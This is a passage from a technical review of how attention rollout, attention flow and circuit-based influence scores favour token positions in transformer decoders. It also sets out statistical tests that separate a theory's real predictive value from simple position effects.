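Lee and Clark also prove an upper limit on how sensitive one token's state can be to another's. The limit is a constant times the product of the matrices I + A over the layers. That product is rollout with w = 0.5, scaled by a factor that is the same for every token. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar theorem, in which a sum over weighted paths limits the sensitivity of the final state if the attention weights do not change with the input. Rollout thus ranks tokens by the upper limit on their influence.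 A token with a high limit may still have little influence, for example because contributions arriving by different paths cancel out.

Some evidence suggests that the extra routes help in practice. *Transformers need glasses!* describes a test in which Gemini 1.5 had to copy either the first digit of a sequence like 01…1 or the last digit of one like 1…10. Copying the last digit was harder, and by about 300 digits the model had begun to answer "one" instead of "zero". But a hint to check carefully improved the results considerably, as did alternating the digits, so the number of routes can't be the only factor.

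### Equal connections

Jin and colleagues isolate the effect of the number of routes by analysing a network in which every connection has the same strength c. They compare rollout and flow with two scores that treat the transformer as an electrical circuit.

In this picture, each connection is a wire, and its strength is the wire's conductance. Resistance is one divided by conductance. Resistances add along a chain of wires, and conductances add when wires run side by side (Doyle and Snell, *Random Walks and Electric Networks*, 1984). The effective resistance between two points is the voltage between them divided by the current, which equals the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole circuit. A low value means the two points are well connected, so Jin and colleagues use its inverse, the effective conductance, as the influence score. They let current flow only in the direction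 that the causal mask allows.

The other electrical score, RIFT, is their own proposal. It uses only the route with the lowest total resistance and takes the inverse of that total.

For three layers and c = 1, the four scores are small enough to calculate by hand:

| Places before the output | Rollout | Flow | Effective conductance | Best single route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
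| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.12 | 0.33 |

Three of the four scores rank the tokens from earliest to latest, although nothing distinguishes the tokens except where they stand. Jin and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers from two upwards:

- Rollout equals cᴸ N(s, t), because all routes have the same weight. It grows like the distance to the power L − 1. In a 28-layer model, doubling a distance that is already much larger than the number of layers multiplies the score by about 2²⁷, or 134 million.
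- Flow equals c(t − s + 1), so it grows in a straight line. The source has t − s + 1 connections to positions from which information can still reach the output, and no more can flow than these can carry. They can all be full at once: each stream jumps to a different position in the first layer, stays there, and jumps to the output in the last.
- Effective conductance lies between c(t − s + 1)/L and c(t − s + 1). The lower value is the conductance of those separate streams side by side, and the upper value is what remains if only the first layer has any resistance. The score also never falls as the source moves away from the output.
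- The best single route always scores c/L, since every route has exactly L connections.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) conjectures that earlier tokens have lower effective resistance because they have more paths to the end. The result for effective conductance confirms this when the connections are equal.

### Why depth favours the first token

Real attention weights cannot all be equal, because the weights from each position must sum to one. The average weight is 1/100 for a position that attends to 100 tokens, but 1/2 for the second position, which attends to only two. This weakens the paths through late positions but does not remove the advantage of early tokens.

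Suppose that every position divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can read, and leave out the residual connections. For a text of three tokens, rollout then gives:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

One layer shows no preference. In the second layer, the output position reads states that already contain earlier tokens, and the first token is in all of them. Chowdhury derives the curve for long texts. With H layers, the influence density at a fraction x of the way through the text is

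(ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

By this formula, the first tenth of the text receives 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two, 60% with three and 80% with four.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the limit is the same when attention is uneven and depends on the words. The proof applies to a decoder that has attention but no residual connections, and whose weight matrices stay within fixed bounds. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the rollout at every position approaches 1, and each later token's share shrinks exponentially.

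Attention paths can be traced backwards as a random walk that starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. At each step, the walk moves to one of the tokens that the current position reads, with a probability equal to the attention weight. Softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights, never gives an allowed token a weight of exactly zero, so each step has at least some small probability ε of landing on the first token. The first token can read only itself, so the walk stays there once it arrives. After enough layers, it has almost certainly arrived.

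The prediction may need many layers to concentrate on the first token, however. If we know only that the first token receives at least 1% of the attention in every layer, up to 75% of the predicted influence could still be on other tokens after 28 layers. The theorem shows that depth shifts the prediction toward the first token, but not how far it has shifted in a particular model.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight, using training data with no preferred position. The test lists contained identical items at two positions, and only the position of the correct one changed. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly under every position encoding the researchers tried. Depth can therefore affect which tokens a trained network uses, at least on a toy task, as well as what rollout predicts.

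### What pushes influence back towards the end

Pretrained transformers do not put all their influence on the first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues address it by putting the residual connections back. They prove three results about how rollout divides influence between early and late tokens, measured by the share of the first k tokens for every possible k:

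- Adding a layer never reduces the share of the first k tokens, so the mask pushes influence towards the start.
- Lowering the attention share w in any layer never increases it, so stronger residual connections push influence towards the end, as in the earlier three-token example.
- Adding a position encoding that favours recent tokens never increases it either. An example is ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from the raw attention score.

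The proofs assume that a later position never puts more of its attention on the first k tokens than an earlier position does. A single head that attends mainly to a particular word would often break this rule, but averages over heads and texts nearly follow it. In the averaged matrices for ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues found violations in at most one in a million comparisons. For models with rotary encoding (RoPE), which represents position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, the figure was 0.42%, and the violations were tiny. The proofs therefore apply better to influence profiles than to single prompts.

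None of the three results determines which push wins. Wu and colleagues have a formula for the contest between the mask and an ALiBi-like penalty, again without residual connections. Up to constant factors, the predicted influence of a token x places back is

C(t + x, x) e⁻ᵐˣ

where t + 1 is the number of layers and m is the size of the penalty per token. The first factor is the number of routes and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. The product is largest near x = t/(eᵐ − 1). For 28 layers, that is about 22 tokens back when m = 0.8 and about 257 when m = 0.1. The constant factors could move the actual peak, but the formula shows how a penalty that favours recent tokens in each layer can produce a preference for more distant ones over the whole network.

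With residual connections, whether rollout collapses onto the first token depends on the total amount of mixing, which is the sum of w over all layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, under similar bounds, that rollout still collapses if this sum is infinite and does not if it is finite. Any fixed w above zero, including the 0.5 that Abnar and Zuidema chose, therefore leads to collapse as layers are added. If w halves with each layer, later tokens keep some influence however deep the network is. A real model has a finite number of layers, so its sum is always finite, and we cannot use the theorem to tell whether its profile is close to collapse.

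The size of w also determines whether the last token stands out. The route that never leaves the last token's residual connection has a weight of (1 − w)ᴸ. With 24 layers, this is 0.29 for w = 0.05 but only 0.00000006 for w = 0.5. Chowdhury describes the residual connection as a strong anchor for the last token at any depth, but this holds only if w is small. Because the route's weight is almost zero at w = 0.5, rollout with w fixed at that value can look almost the same as rollout with no residual connection.

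In a network with random weights, the even-attention theory is close to correct. For an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, Chowdhury reports a Spearman correlation of 0.99 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 between the predicted profile and gradients. Removing the rotary encoding hardly changed the measured profile, since rotating random vectors does not make any pair more alike. Measured influence can follow the number of routes when attention is nearly even. After training, attention is much less even, so the number of routes may no longer be a good guide to how much information they carry.

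### How strongly the scores follow position in trained models

Jin and colleagues tested this in two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, before and after instruction tuning. They used 192 retrieval prompts for each version and correlated every score with closeness to the output. A value of −1 means that the score ranks the tokens from earliest to latest:

| Score | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
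|---|---|---|
| Rollout | −0.73 | −0.60 |
| Flow | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Effective conductance, attention weights | −0.96 | −0.91 |
| Effective conductance, Jacobian weights | −0.99 | −0.98 |
| Best single route (RIFT) | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The Jacobian weights replace attention weights with a direct measurement of how sensitive a token's state after each layer is to another token's state before it. With these weights, the score followed position even more closely, although they account for the value vectors and other parts of the layer that attention weights leave out.

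To find out how much the measured strengths contributed, Jin and colleagues replaced them all with the same constant. This structural null keeps the theory's calculation and the shape of the network but discards everything specific to the model and the prompt. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the Jacobian-based ranking in the base model and 0.98 in the instruction-tuned model, so measuring the connections had made almost no difference to the order of the tokens. The null was nearly unrelated to the measured effects of replacing tokens, with correlations of −0.13 and 0.00. These are the correlations for token distance with the sign reversed, because effective conductance ranks tokens by distance when all connections are equal.

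Flow correlates perfectly with position because the last layer's connections limit how much can reach the output. Information that starts at position s can reach the output at position t only through positions s to t, so its flow cannot exceed the sum of the last-layer weights on those positions, including the residual connection. In the instruction-tuned model, flow exactly equaled this sum. Moving s back one place adds another positive weight to the sum, so an earlier token must score higher whatever the words are.

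In the earlier three-token example, where w was 0.5, the output position had weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the three tokens. With two layers, flow ranked the first token last. With four layers that all have the same weights, the scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, because each token's score is the sum of its own weight and those of all later tokens. Flow now ranks the first token highest, even though the output position gives it the least weight.

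The pattern appeared again in a later test on new prompts. For the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, flow's correlation with closeness was weaker, at −0.67 to −0.55. Across all nine test sets, the correlation with closeness ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 for rollout and from −0.96 to −0.89 for effective conductance.

### Depth and spread

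Jin and colleagues also cut the network off after different numbers of layers and recalculated the scores. Averaged over the two 1.7B models, the correlation between effective conductance and closeness was −0.50 after two layers and −0.79 after four, and it approached −1 with further depth. The correlations for flow were nearly the same. Rollout's correlation was 0.59 after two layers, so it favoured late tokens at that depth, but it fell to −0.66 after all 28. This fits Herasimchyk and colleagues' finding that each added layer moves rollout towards the start of the sequence. The correlation for the best single route stayed weakly positive and ended at 0.14.

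The choice of weights matters as well as depth. In a pilot study, Jin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on similar retrieval tasks. Its effective conductance had a correlation of −0.89 with closeness when they used attention weights, but only −0.16 when they used Jacobian weights. They conclude that the correlation depends on how widely each token spreads its weight. If only a few connections carry much weight, most of the possible routes are too weak to matter, and early tokens gain little from having more of them.

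This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that position dependence is not a fixed property of a formula, since the same formula can follow position in one model and hardly at all in another. Many routes can also appear open when judged by attention weights but few when judged by the Jacobian. In the 1.7B models the two kinds of weight gave similar results, so the routes there do seem to be widely open by both measures.

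### Following position in the wrong direction

A score that follows position agrees better with measured influence when both favour the same end of the text. Jin and colleagues included 34 prompts in which the model had to combine two facts placed just before the question. Late tokens therefore mattered more, and closeness to the output had a correlation of 0.50 with measured influence. Flow ranked the tokens in the opposite order, so its correlation was −0.50. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where early tokens mattered slightly more, flow's correlation was 0.14. Flow followed position in both cases, and only the location of the relevant words differed.

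Position can therefore lower a theory's agreement with measured influence as well as raise it. Rollout may capture some real information about the words but still correlate poorly because it strongly favors the wrong end of the input, or it may correlate well only because it favors the right end. Which end it favors can also change with the number of layers, as the truncated networks show, and with the choice of w, so results from a shallow model or a single value of w are weak evidence about rollout in general.

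### Dividing by the number of reachable tokens

Abnar and Zuidema advised normalising rollout and flow in decoders for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but they gave no formula and did not test the idea.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, turned the proposal into a precise requirement for flow. If all attention weights have the same value c, every token should receive a flow of exactly c, whatever its position. Jin and colleagues' result for equal connections implies that the flow in this case is c(t − s + 1), so it must be divided by t − s + 1, the number of positions from the source to the output.

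A score can meet this requirement and still be poor when the weights are unequal. In the four-layer example, dividing 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.33, 0.45 and 0.60, which reverses the ranking so that the latest token comes first. Where flow equals the running sum of last-layer weights, the corrected score is the average weight over the stretch from the token to the output. For a token far back, this average depends mostly on the other tokens in the stretch, so it still reveals little about the token itself.

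Rollout's score would need a divisor other than the number of routes. Dividing by that number would make the score constant if all connections were equal, but attention weights that sum to one already weaken many of those routes. The score of a token 100 places back would shrink by a factor of about 10²⁷, which would probably turn the preference for early tokens into an extreme preference for late ones. Rollout with evenly divided attention, as in Chowdhury's theory, would be a fairer divisor because its weights also sum to one.

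Metzger and colleagues still found a strong preference for the first token in GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version trained on Reddit conversations. They suggest that the first token may have been useful to DialoGPT because its training data contained many very short messages. The preference could also come from attention sinks or from a correction that removes only part of the structural bias. They did not compare flow with measured influence, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

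Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow. Their results are strong evidence against using those versions to rank tokens in decoders like the ones they studied, but don't show whether a position-normalised version would do better.

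## How can the share owed to position be separated from what a theory adds?

Five tests can show how much of a theory's correlation with measured influence is owed to position. From weakest to strongest, an experimenter can:

- report how well position alone correlates with measured influence;
- subtract that correlation from the theory's own, prompt by prompt;
- calculate a partial rank correlation, which removes position from both rankings;
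- compare only tokens that are equally far from the output;
- measure how much the theory improves predictions for new prompts, compared with a baseline that already uses position, word frequency and punctuation.

An invented prompt of six tokens is enough to show how the first three work. Rank 6 is the most influential token:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
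| Recency | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Measured influence | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Theory A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Theory B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Six tokens are far too few to test a real theory, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

### Position's own score

For six tokens, the Spearman formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/210. The squared differences from the measured ranks sum to 4 for recency, 8 for Theory A and 2 for Theory B, so the correlations are 0.89, 0.77 and 0.94. Recency, which only numbers the tokens in order, does better than Theory A, whose 0.77 would look like good agreement in a paper that reported no baseline.

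With N prompts, the paired difference is

D = (1/N) Σᵢ (ρ_theory,i − ρ_position,i)

In the example, D is −0.11 for Theory A and +0.06 for Theory B. Subtracting within each prompt helps because some prompts are easier or less noisy than others, which affects both scores. To estimate the uncertainty in D, Jin and colleagues resample whole prompts from their data 10,000 times and recalculate D each time. They also fixed their baselines and criterion for success before measuring influence in the test prompts, so they could not pick a weak baseline afterwards.

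A fair position rule must allow for either early or late tokens mattering more. If early tokens matter more in a task, a rule that favours later tokens will score below zero, and even a useless theory will score higher. The experimenter can choose the rule's direction using a separate set of prompts.

The paired difference can also miss what a theory adds. Suppose a theory's predictions and position each correlate at 0.6 with measured influence but not with each other. The paired difference is then zero, even though the predictions contain information about influence that position lacks.

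### Removing position from the ranks

A partial rank correlation detects that information. Write T for the theory's ranks, M for the measured ranks and P for the position ranks. Then

ρ(T,M | P) = [ρ(T,M) − ρ(T,P) ρ(M,P)] / √[(1 − ρ(T,P)²)(1 − ρ(M,P)²)]

In the case just described, this gives 0.6/√(1 − 0.36) = 0.75. For the six tokens, Theory A has a correlation of 0.943 with recency and Theory B has one of 0.771:

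- Theory A: (0.771 − 0.943 × 0.886) / √(0.111 × 0.216) = −0.41
- Theory B: (0.943 − 0.771 × 0.886) / √(0.405 × 0.216) = 0.88

The same numbers come from fitting a straight line that predicts each set of ranks from recency, and then correlating what the lines fail to predict. These leftovers, or residuals, show where the two theories differ:

| Residual | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
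|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured influence | 0.71 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.06 | −0.83 | 0.29 |
| Theory A | −0.14 | 0.91 | −1.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Theory B | 1.43 | −1.34 | −1.11 | 1.11 | −0.66 | 0.57 |

Token 2 has less influence than its position suggests. Theory B predicts this, while Theory A predicts the opposite. Theory A scores 0.77 because its predictions resemble those based on recency, and where they differ, they are mostly wrong.

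The usual significance test for a partial correlation has n − 2 − k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of variables controlled for. That leaves three here, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Even Theory B's correlation barely reaches that threshold.

Removing position can also raise a theory's score. If a theory correlates at −0.7 with recency and 0.1 with measured influence, and recency correlates at 0.2 with measured influence, the theory's partial correlation with measured influence is 0.34. Such a theory ranks words fairly well once position is removed, but it favours early words while measured influence leans towards recent ones. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow almost always ranks words in exactly the reverse order of recency. Every residual is then zero and the partial correlation is undefined (0/0), which leaves nothing to test.

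The order of ranking and adjustment matters. *Are your covariates under control?* reports that when researchers removed the effect of age or sex from questionnaire data and then converted the residuals to ranks, the ranking brought back a correlation with the variable they had removed. Ranking before adjusting avoided the problem.

### When the profile is U-shaped

The calculation above removes only a straight-line relationship between the ranks. This is enough if influence keeps rising towards the output, even at an uneven rate, because ranking turns any such rise into a straight line. The calculation fails if tokens at both ends of the text have more influence than those in the middle.

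Suppose seven tokens have influences of 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, and a theory predicts exactly these values. Their correlation with recency is zero, because the fall in the first half cancels the rise in the second. Controlling for recency therefore changes nothing, and the partial correlation between predicted and measured influence is 1, even though the theory uses only position.

This is a practical concern because several of the models Rahimi and colleagues tested favoured both ends in their early layers. Controlling for closeness to the start as well as to the output would help. A more thorough solution is to estimate a separate average for each position, or each narrow band of positions, and subtract it from both the predictions and the measurements.

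### Comparing tokens at equal distances

Geneticists have dealt with a similar problem in Hi-C, an experiment that measures how often pairs of sites on a chromosome come into contact. Sites close together on the chromosome touch far more often than distant ones. In one comparison in *HiCRep* (2017), the Pearson correlation was 0.91 between two samples of the same cell type and 0.92 between samples of two unrelated cell types. The shared decline in contact with distance was strong enough to hide the differences between the cells.

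*HiCRep* sorts pairs of sites by distance, calculates a correlation among pairs at the same distance, and takes a weighted average over distances. In 11 cancer cell lines, this score was at least 0.1 higher for repeat samples of a line than for any comparison with a different line. Ordinary Pearson and Spearman correlations failed to separate the two kinds of comparison in more than half of the lines.

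The experimenter would collect the tokens at one distance from the output in many prompts, correlate their predicted and measured influence, and repeat this for other distances. The prompts should have the same length so that tokens equally far from the output are also equally far from the start. A theory whose scores depend only on position gives every token in such a group the same score, so it cannot explain why their measured influence differs.

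Tokens within a single prompt cannot be matched exactly on position, because each position holds only one token. They can instead be compared within narrow bands of positions. These bands need to be very narrow near the output but can widen farther from it, as the influence curve flattens.

The sliding-window design described earlier is another form of matching, because it moves the same words through every position. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compares words by averaging each word's attribution score over all the positions in the window. In all three models, interjections had the highest scores and adpositions, such as "in" and "of", the lowest. Averaging a theory's predictions in the same way would show whether the theory ranks the words correctly when position gives none of them an advantage.

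Another check that takes little compute is to compare a theory's predictions for one prompt with the influence measured in a different prompt of the same length. The words no longer correspond, so any correlation must come from position or from a layout that the prompts share. If this correlation is nearly as high as when the predictions and measurements come from the same prompt, the theory adds little about the particular words.

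Matching removes much of the easily predicted variation but leaves the noise. *HiCRep* had to average neighbouring measurements before matching, and without this step its score no longer recovered the known relationships among cell types. Here, averaging neighbouring tokens would blur the differences between words that the test is meant to detect, so more prompts or repeated measurements would be better.

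### Predicting new prompts

The most demanding test asks whether a theory improves predictions for prompts that played no part in fitting. On one set of prompts, the experimenter fits a baseline regression such as

mⱼ = s₁(distance to the output) + s₂(distance to the start) + a · rarity + b · punctuation

where mⱼ is the measured influence of token j, and s₁ and s₂ are curves whose shapes the regression learns from the data. A second regression adds c times the theory's score. Both regressions then predict influence in new prompts. Their accuracy is

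R² = 1 − MSE / MSE₀

where MSE is the mean squared error and MSE₀ is the error from always predicting the average of the first set. The theory's contribution is the difference between the two values of R². Influence can be much larger near the output than elsewhere, so it is sensible to use its logarithm or its rank within the prompt. Otherwise the last few tokens may dominate the result.

Suppose that on new prompts the baseline alone has an R² of 0.45, the theory alone 0.50, and the two together 0.52. The theory beats the baseline, but adding it to the baseline raises R² by only 0.07. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, express such results as the share of a model's predictive success that a simpler baseline can account for. Leaving out their corrections for overfitting, the formula is

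share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_baseline) / R²_theory

which here gives 1 − 0.07/0.50 = 86%.

They developed this measure to study how well the internal states of language models predict brain activity. An influential earlier study had reported that GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, predicted all the explainable variation in one set of brain recordings. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT2-XL with a baseline that uses only position in the text and the rate at which words occur. This baseline accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL predicted on sentences and nearly 100% on spoken stories. With the addition of word embeddings that ignore context, it accounted for over 85% on short written passages. Position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT2-XL predicted in all three datasets.

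These percentages concern brain recordings and don't directly measure token influence, but they show that a complex predictor can correlate well with its target while adding little to a simple baseline.

The data used for testing must be separate from the data used for fitting. The earlier study randomly assigned individual sentences to fitting and testing, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both. Brain activity at neighbouring moments is similar for reasons unrelated to language. Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor using only information about which moments were close together, and under random assignment it matched or beat GPT2-XL. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, its predictive success fell to zero, while GPT2-XL retained some. Experiments on token influence should therefore hold out whole prompts rather than random tokens, because tokens in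 the same sentence may share a topic or an answer.

The sign of c also needs checking. In the six-token example, recency alone has an R² of 0.78 on the measured ranks. Adding Theory B raises it to 0.95, and adding Theory A raises it to 0.82. But c is negative for Theory A, so the improvement comes from using the theory's predictions in reverse. Part of the improvement is also guaranteed, since an extra predictor can never lower R² on the data used for fitting.

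### Prompts of different lengths

Some analysts pool all tokens from all prompts into one correlation. Oh and Schuler, for example, compared their importance measure with attention weights and gradients over more than 163 million pairs of values from one collection of texts. They wanted to know whether the measures were redundant, and pooling is a simple way to summarise that, but it can mislead as a test of whether a theory ranks tokens correctly within a prompt.

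Suppose one prompt has 5 tokens and another has 20, and the measured influences in each sum to one. A theory that uses no information about the tokens gives every token in a prompt the same share, 0.20 in the short prompt and 0.05 in the long one. If every token in the short prompt has a larger measured share than any token in the long one, the pooled Spearman correlation is 0.69. This correlation comes entirely from the difference in prompt length. Within each prompt, the predicted shares are all equal, so a correlation can't be computed.

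Rollout can have this problem because its scores sum to one in every prompt. Calculating the correlation within each prompt and then averaging over prompts solves it. The precision of that average depends mostly on the number of prompts, not the number of tokens, and millions of tokens may come from only a few hundred documents.

### Neighbouring points on smooth curves

Averaging over many texts produces a smooth influence profile, and the predicted profile is usually smooth too. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly equal, so correlating two profiles of 256 positions tests the prediction on far fewer than 256 independent observations.

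In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) used English statistics for the 46 years from 1866 to 1911 to demonstrate the problem. The proportion of marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate. The standard formula, which assumes that each year's value is independent of the last, gives a typical chance correlation of 1/√46, or about 0.15, for unrelated quantities. Under that assumption, a correlation of 0.95 would be practically impossible by chance. But both series fell for most of the period, so their values were not independent. Two short stretches of slowly changing data are each likely to be rising or falling, so they often correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

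Ernst, Shepp and Wyner, in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*, calculated how large this effect is for random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. For two unrelated walks, the correlation has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, about the same as for five independent pairs of observations. Longer walks do not reduce this spread. In their simulations with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

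Unlike random walks, influence profiles may have trends that are real and repeatable. But the shared rise of the prediction and the measurement towards the output is still one similarity rather than 256, even though it can be enough for a perfect Spearman correlation.

An experimenter can instead correlate the changes from one position to the next. Ernst and colleagues note that the correlation between the steps of two unrelated walks tends to zero as the number of steps grows, unlike the correlation between the walks themselves. The changes in an influence profile are small and noisy, so this method requires many texts. An experimenter can also treat each model as one observation and test the theory on a range of models, preferably from different families, since closely related models may not be independent either.

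### Noisy measurements

A low correlation does not always mean that the theory is wrong, because even a perfect theory cannot predict random error in the measurements. If two repeated measurements have a correlation of r and their errors are independent, the highest correlation a theory can expect with a single measurement is about √r. Averaging m measurements raises this to

√[ m r / (1 + (m − 1) r) ]

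For r = 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80 with one measurement, 0.88 with two and 0.94 with four. The formula assumes Pearson correlations, so it is only a guide for rank correlations, as Jin and colleagues note when they use it for their replacement experiments.

Position may also account for part of the measured reliability. Suppose two measurements have a correlation of 0.80 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.70 with position. After controlling for position, their partial correlation is (0.80 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) = 0.61. The ceiling for a theory's partial correlation is therefore about √0.61 = 0.78, rather than the √0.80 = 0.89 implied by the raw correlation. A theory with a partial correlation of 0.55 reaches 70% of the correct ceiling, and comparing it with 0.89 would understate its performance.

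Reliability can also vary with distance, as Xue, Zhang and Li (2026) emphasise for contacts between chromosome sites in *Assessing reproducibility of Hi-C chromatin interactions using stratum-adjusted irreproducible discovery rate*. Tokens far from the output often have little influence, so measurement noise may easily change their ranking. A theory that seems to fail on distant tokens might therefore predict their influence as well as the measurements allow. Calculating the ceiling separately for each band of distances would test this.

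Noise in the baseline has the opposite effect and favours the theory. Position is known exactly, but a word count from a public corpus is only a rough substitute for how often the model saw a word in training. Controlling for this count leaves some of the effect of frequency in the data, and a theory built on attention weights may appear to explain what is really due to frequency.

### Position as a cause

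Partial correlation, matching and held-out gain all credit position with any variation that it and the theory both explain. In the regression example, the theory alone explained 0.50 of the variation and the baseline alone 0.45, but together only 0.52. The theory therefore adds 0.07 to the baseline, the baseline adds 0.02 to the theory, and they share the remaining 0.43. The regression can't determine which of them accounts for the shared part.

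Crediting position with the agreement that both it and the theory can account for is reasonable if position is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the predictions and the measurements but the theory does not explain how it affects influence. It can be unfair if the theory does explain that effect. Suppose early tokens have more influence in some model because the causal mask gives them more routes to the output. A theory that adds up the routes would predict this correctly, and controlling for position would remove that correct prediction. Likewise, if common words have little influence because they receive little attention, controlling for word frequency removes a correct prediction.

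This objection has force because position affects the model's computation. The causal mask and the position encoding both depend on it, and Rahimi and colleagues found that the same words had different importance in different positions. A token's position can change its influence, unlike time in Yule's discussion of the marriage statistics. Yule could write that "I cannot regard time per se as a causal factor" because the calendar year does not itself change the death rate.

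The same difficulty arises in the brain studies. In the recordings of people reading sentences, activity at many electrodes increases from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Hadidi and colleagues conclude that their baseline may be predicting a response to position, to content that changes with position, or to both.

The tests are still useful despite this objection, but it limits what a poor result means. If a theory's partial correlation, matched correlation and held-out gain are all close to zero, and the measurements are reliable enough to have shown a difference, the theory adds nothing useful beyond position, whether position is a cause or a confounder. Someone who wants to rank the tokens in a prompt could use the position rule instead.

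Those tests can't show whether the theory correctly explains the effect of position, because they remove that effect before scoring the theory. Testing that requires cases where the effect of position varies. A flexible curve fitted to one model's measurements will describe that model well, but it gives no reason to expect a different profile of influence across positions in another model. A theory that takes its inputs from the model can predict, before anyone measures influence, that late tokens will have more influence in one model and early tokens in another. It can also predict how the profile should change if the experimenter alters the position encoding. If such predictions are accurate, the theory deserves credit for them even if its partial correlation within every model is zero.

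The structural null, which gives all connections the same strength, is also useful here. If it predicts these differences as well as the measured attention weights do, the weights add nothing to what the network's shape already explains.

Theory A could therefore still be correct about why late tokens matter more in its prompt. Its partial correlation of −0.41 is evidence against its ranking of the words after controlling for recency, but not against its explanation of the recency effect. Its raw correlation of 0.77 doesn't support that explanation either, because token position alone gives a higher correlation without explaining why late tokens matter more.

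## Would a simple position rule match average influence profiles as well as the theories do?

Herasimchyk and colleagues report no uniform or recency baseline, but their figures are enough to estimate how several simple position rules would have done. Their theory does better than rules that only favour late tokens. It also clearly beats a uniform profile, which gives every position the same influence, in three of their ten models. In the other seven, the figures don't show which is better. Chowdhury's theory, which describes untrained networks, predicts an order of tokens that a one-line rule reproduces.

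### How the prediction is built

The theory is a version of attention rollout, so it needs an attention matrix A and an attention share w for each layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure w by running 1,000 texts through the model. In each layer they record the size r of the residual state before the attention update, the size a of the update, and the size s of the two added together. Then

w = (s + a − r) / (2s)

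The update has size a on its own and changes the total by s − r when added to the residual state. The formula averages these two numbers and divides by the total.

Suppose r = 4 and a = 3. If the update points in the same direction as the residual state, s = 7 and w = 0.43. If the two are at right angles, s = 5 and w = 0.40. If they point in opposite directions, s = 1 and w = 0, because the update only cancels part of the residual state. The first version of the paper used the simpler formula a/(a + r), which gives 0.43 in all three cases.

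The attention matrix depends on how the model encodes position. For ALiBi models, the researchers zero out the part of the raw attention score that depends on the words, leaving only the distance penalty. With a penalty of 0.5 per token, the third token of any text gives the first three tokens weights of 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51.

The same step is impossible for RoPE models because it would remove the position signal along with the words. For these models, Herasimchyk and colleagues measure how much each token contributes to each later one, including the effect of the value vectors, and average the results over the texts.

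They then multiply the averaged layers together. This is an approximation, because the average of a product generally differs from the product of averages. In their checks, neither of the two approximations involved shifted the predicted profile by more than 0.0065 in Wasserstein distance.

The resulting curve is a position rule, but its shape comes from measurements of the model's layers, not of influence. If a simpler rule matched the profile equally well, those layer measurements would be unnecessary for predicting the profile.

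### Rank correlations in the first version

The first version appeared in February 2026 as *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias*. It compared the theory with the attention-only rollout of Wu and colleagues and reported these results for two ALiBi models, BLOOM with 176 billion parameters and MPT with 7 billion:

| | bloom-176b | mpt-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman, attention-only rollout | −0.57 | −0.43 |
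| Spearman, theory without content | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Spearman, theory with measured content | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Wasserstein, theory without content | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Wasserstein, theory with measured content | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If attention-only rollout, which favours the first token, also ranks all the other tokens strictly from earliest to latest, its order is the exact reverse of recency. A plain recency rule would then have scored about +0.57 for bloom-176b and +0.43 for mpt-7b, which are rollout's negative correlations with the sign reversed.

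This inference depends on that strict order, which is plausible for networks with 70 and 32 layers. ALiBi's distance penalty could disturb the order, though, because such a penalty can produce a peak partway back from the output. If the inference holds, the theory's 0.91 and 0.88 are well above the values for recency.

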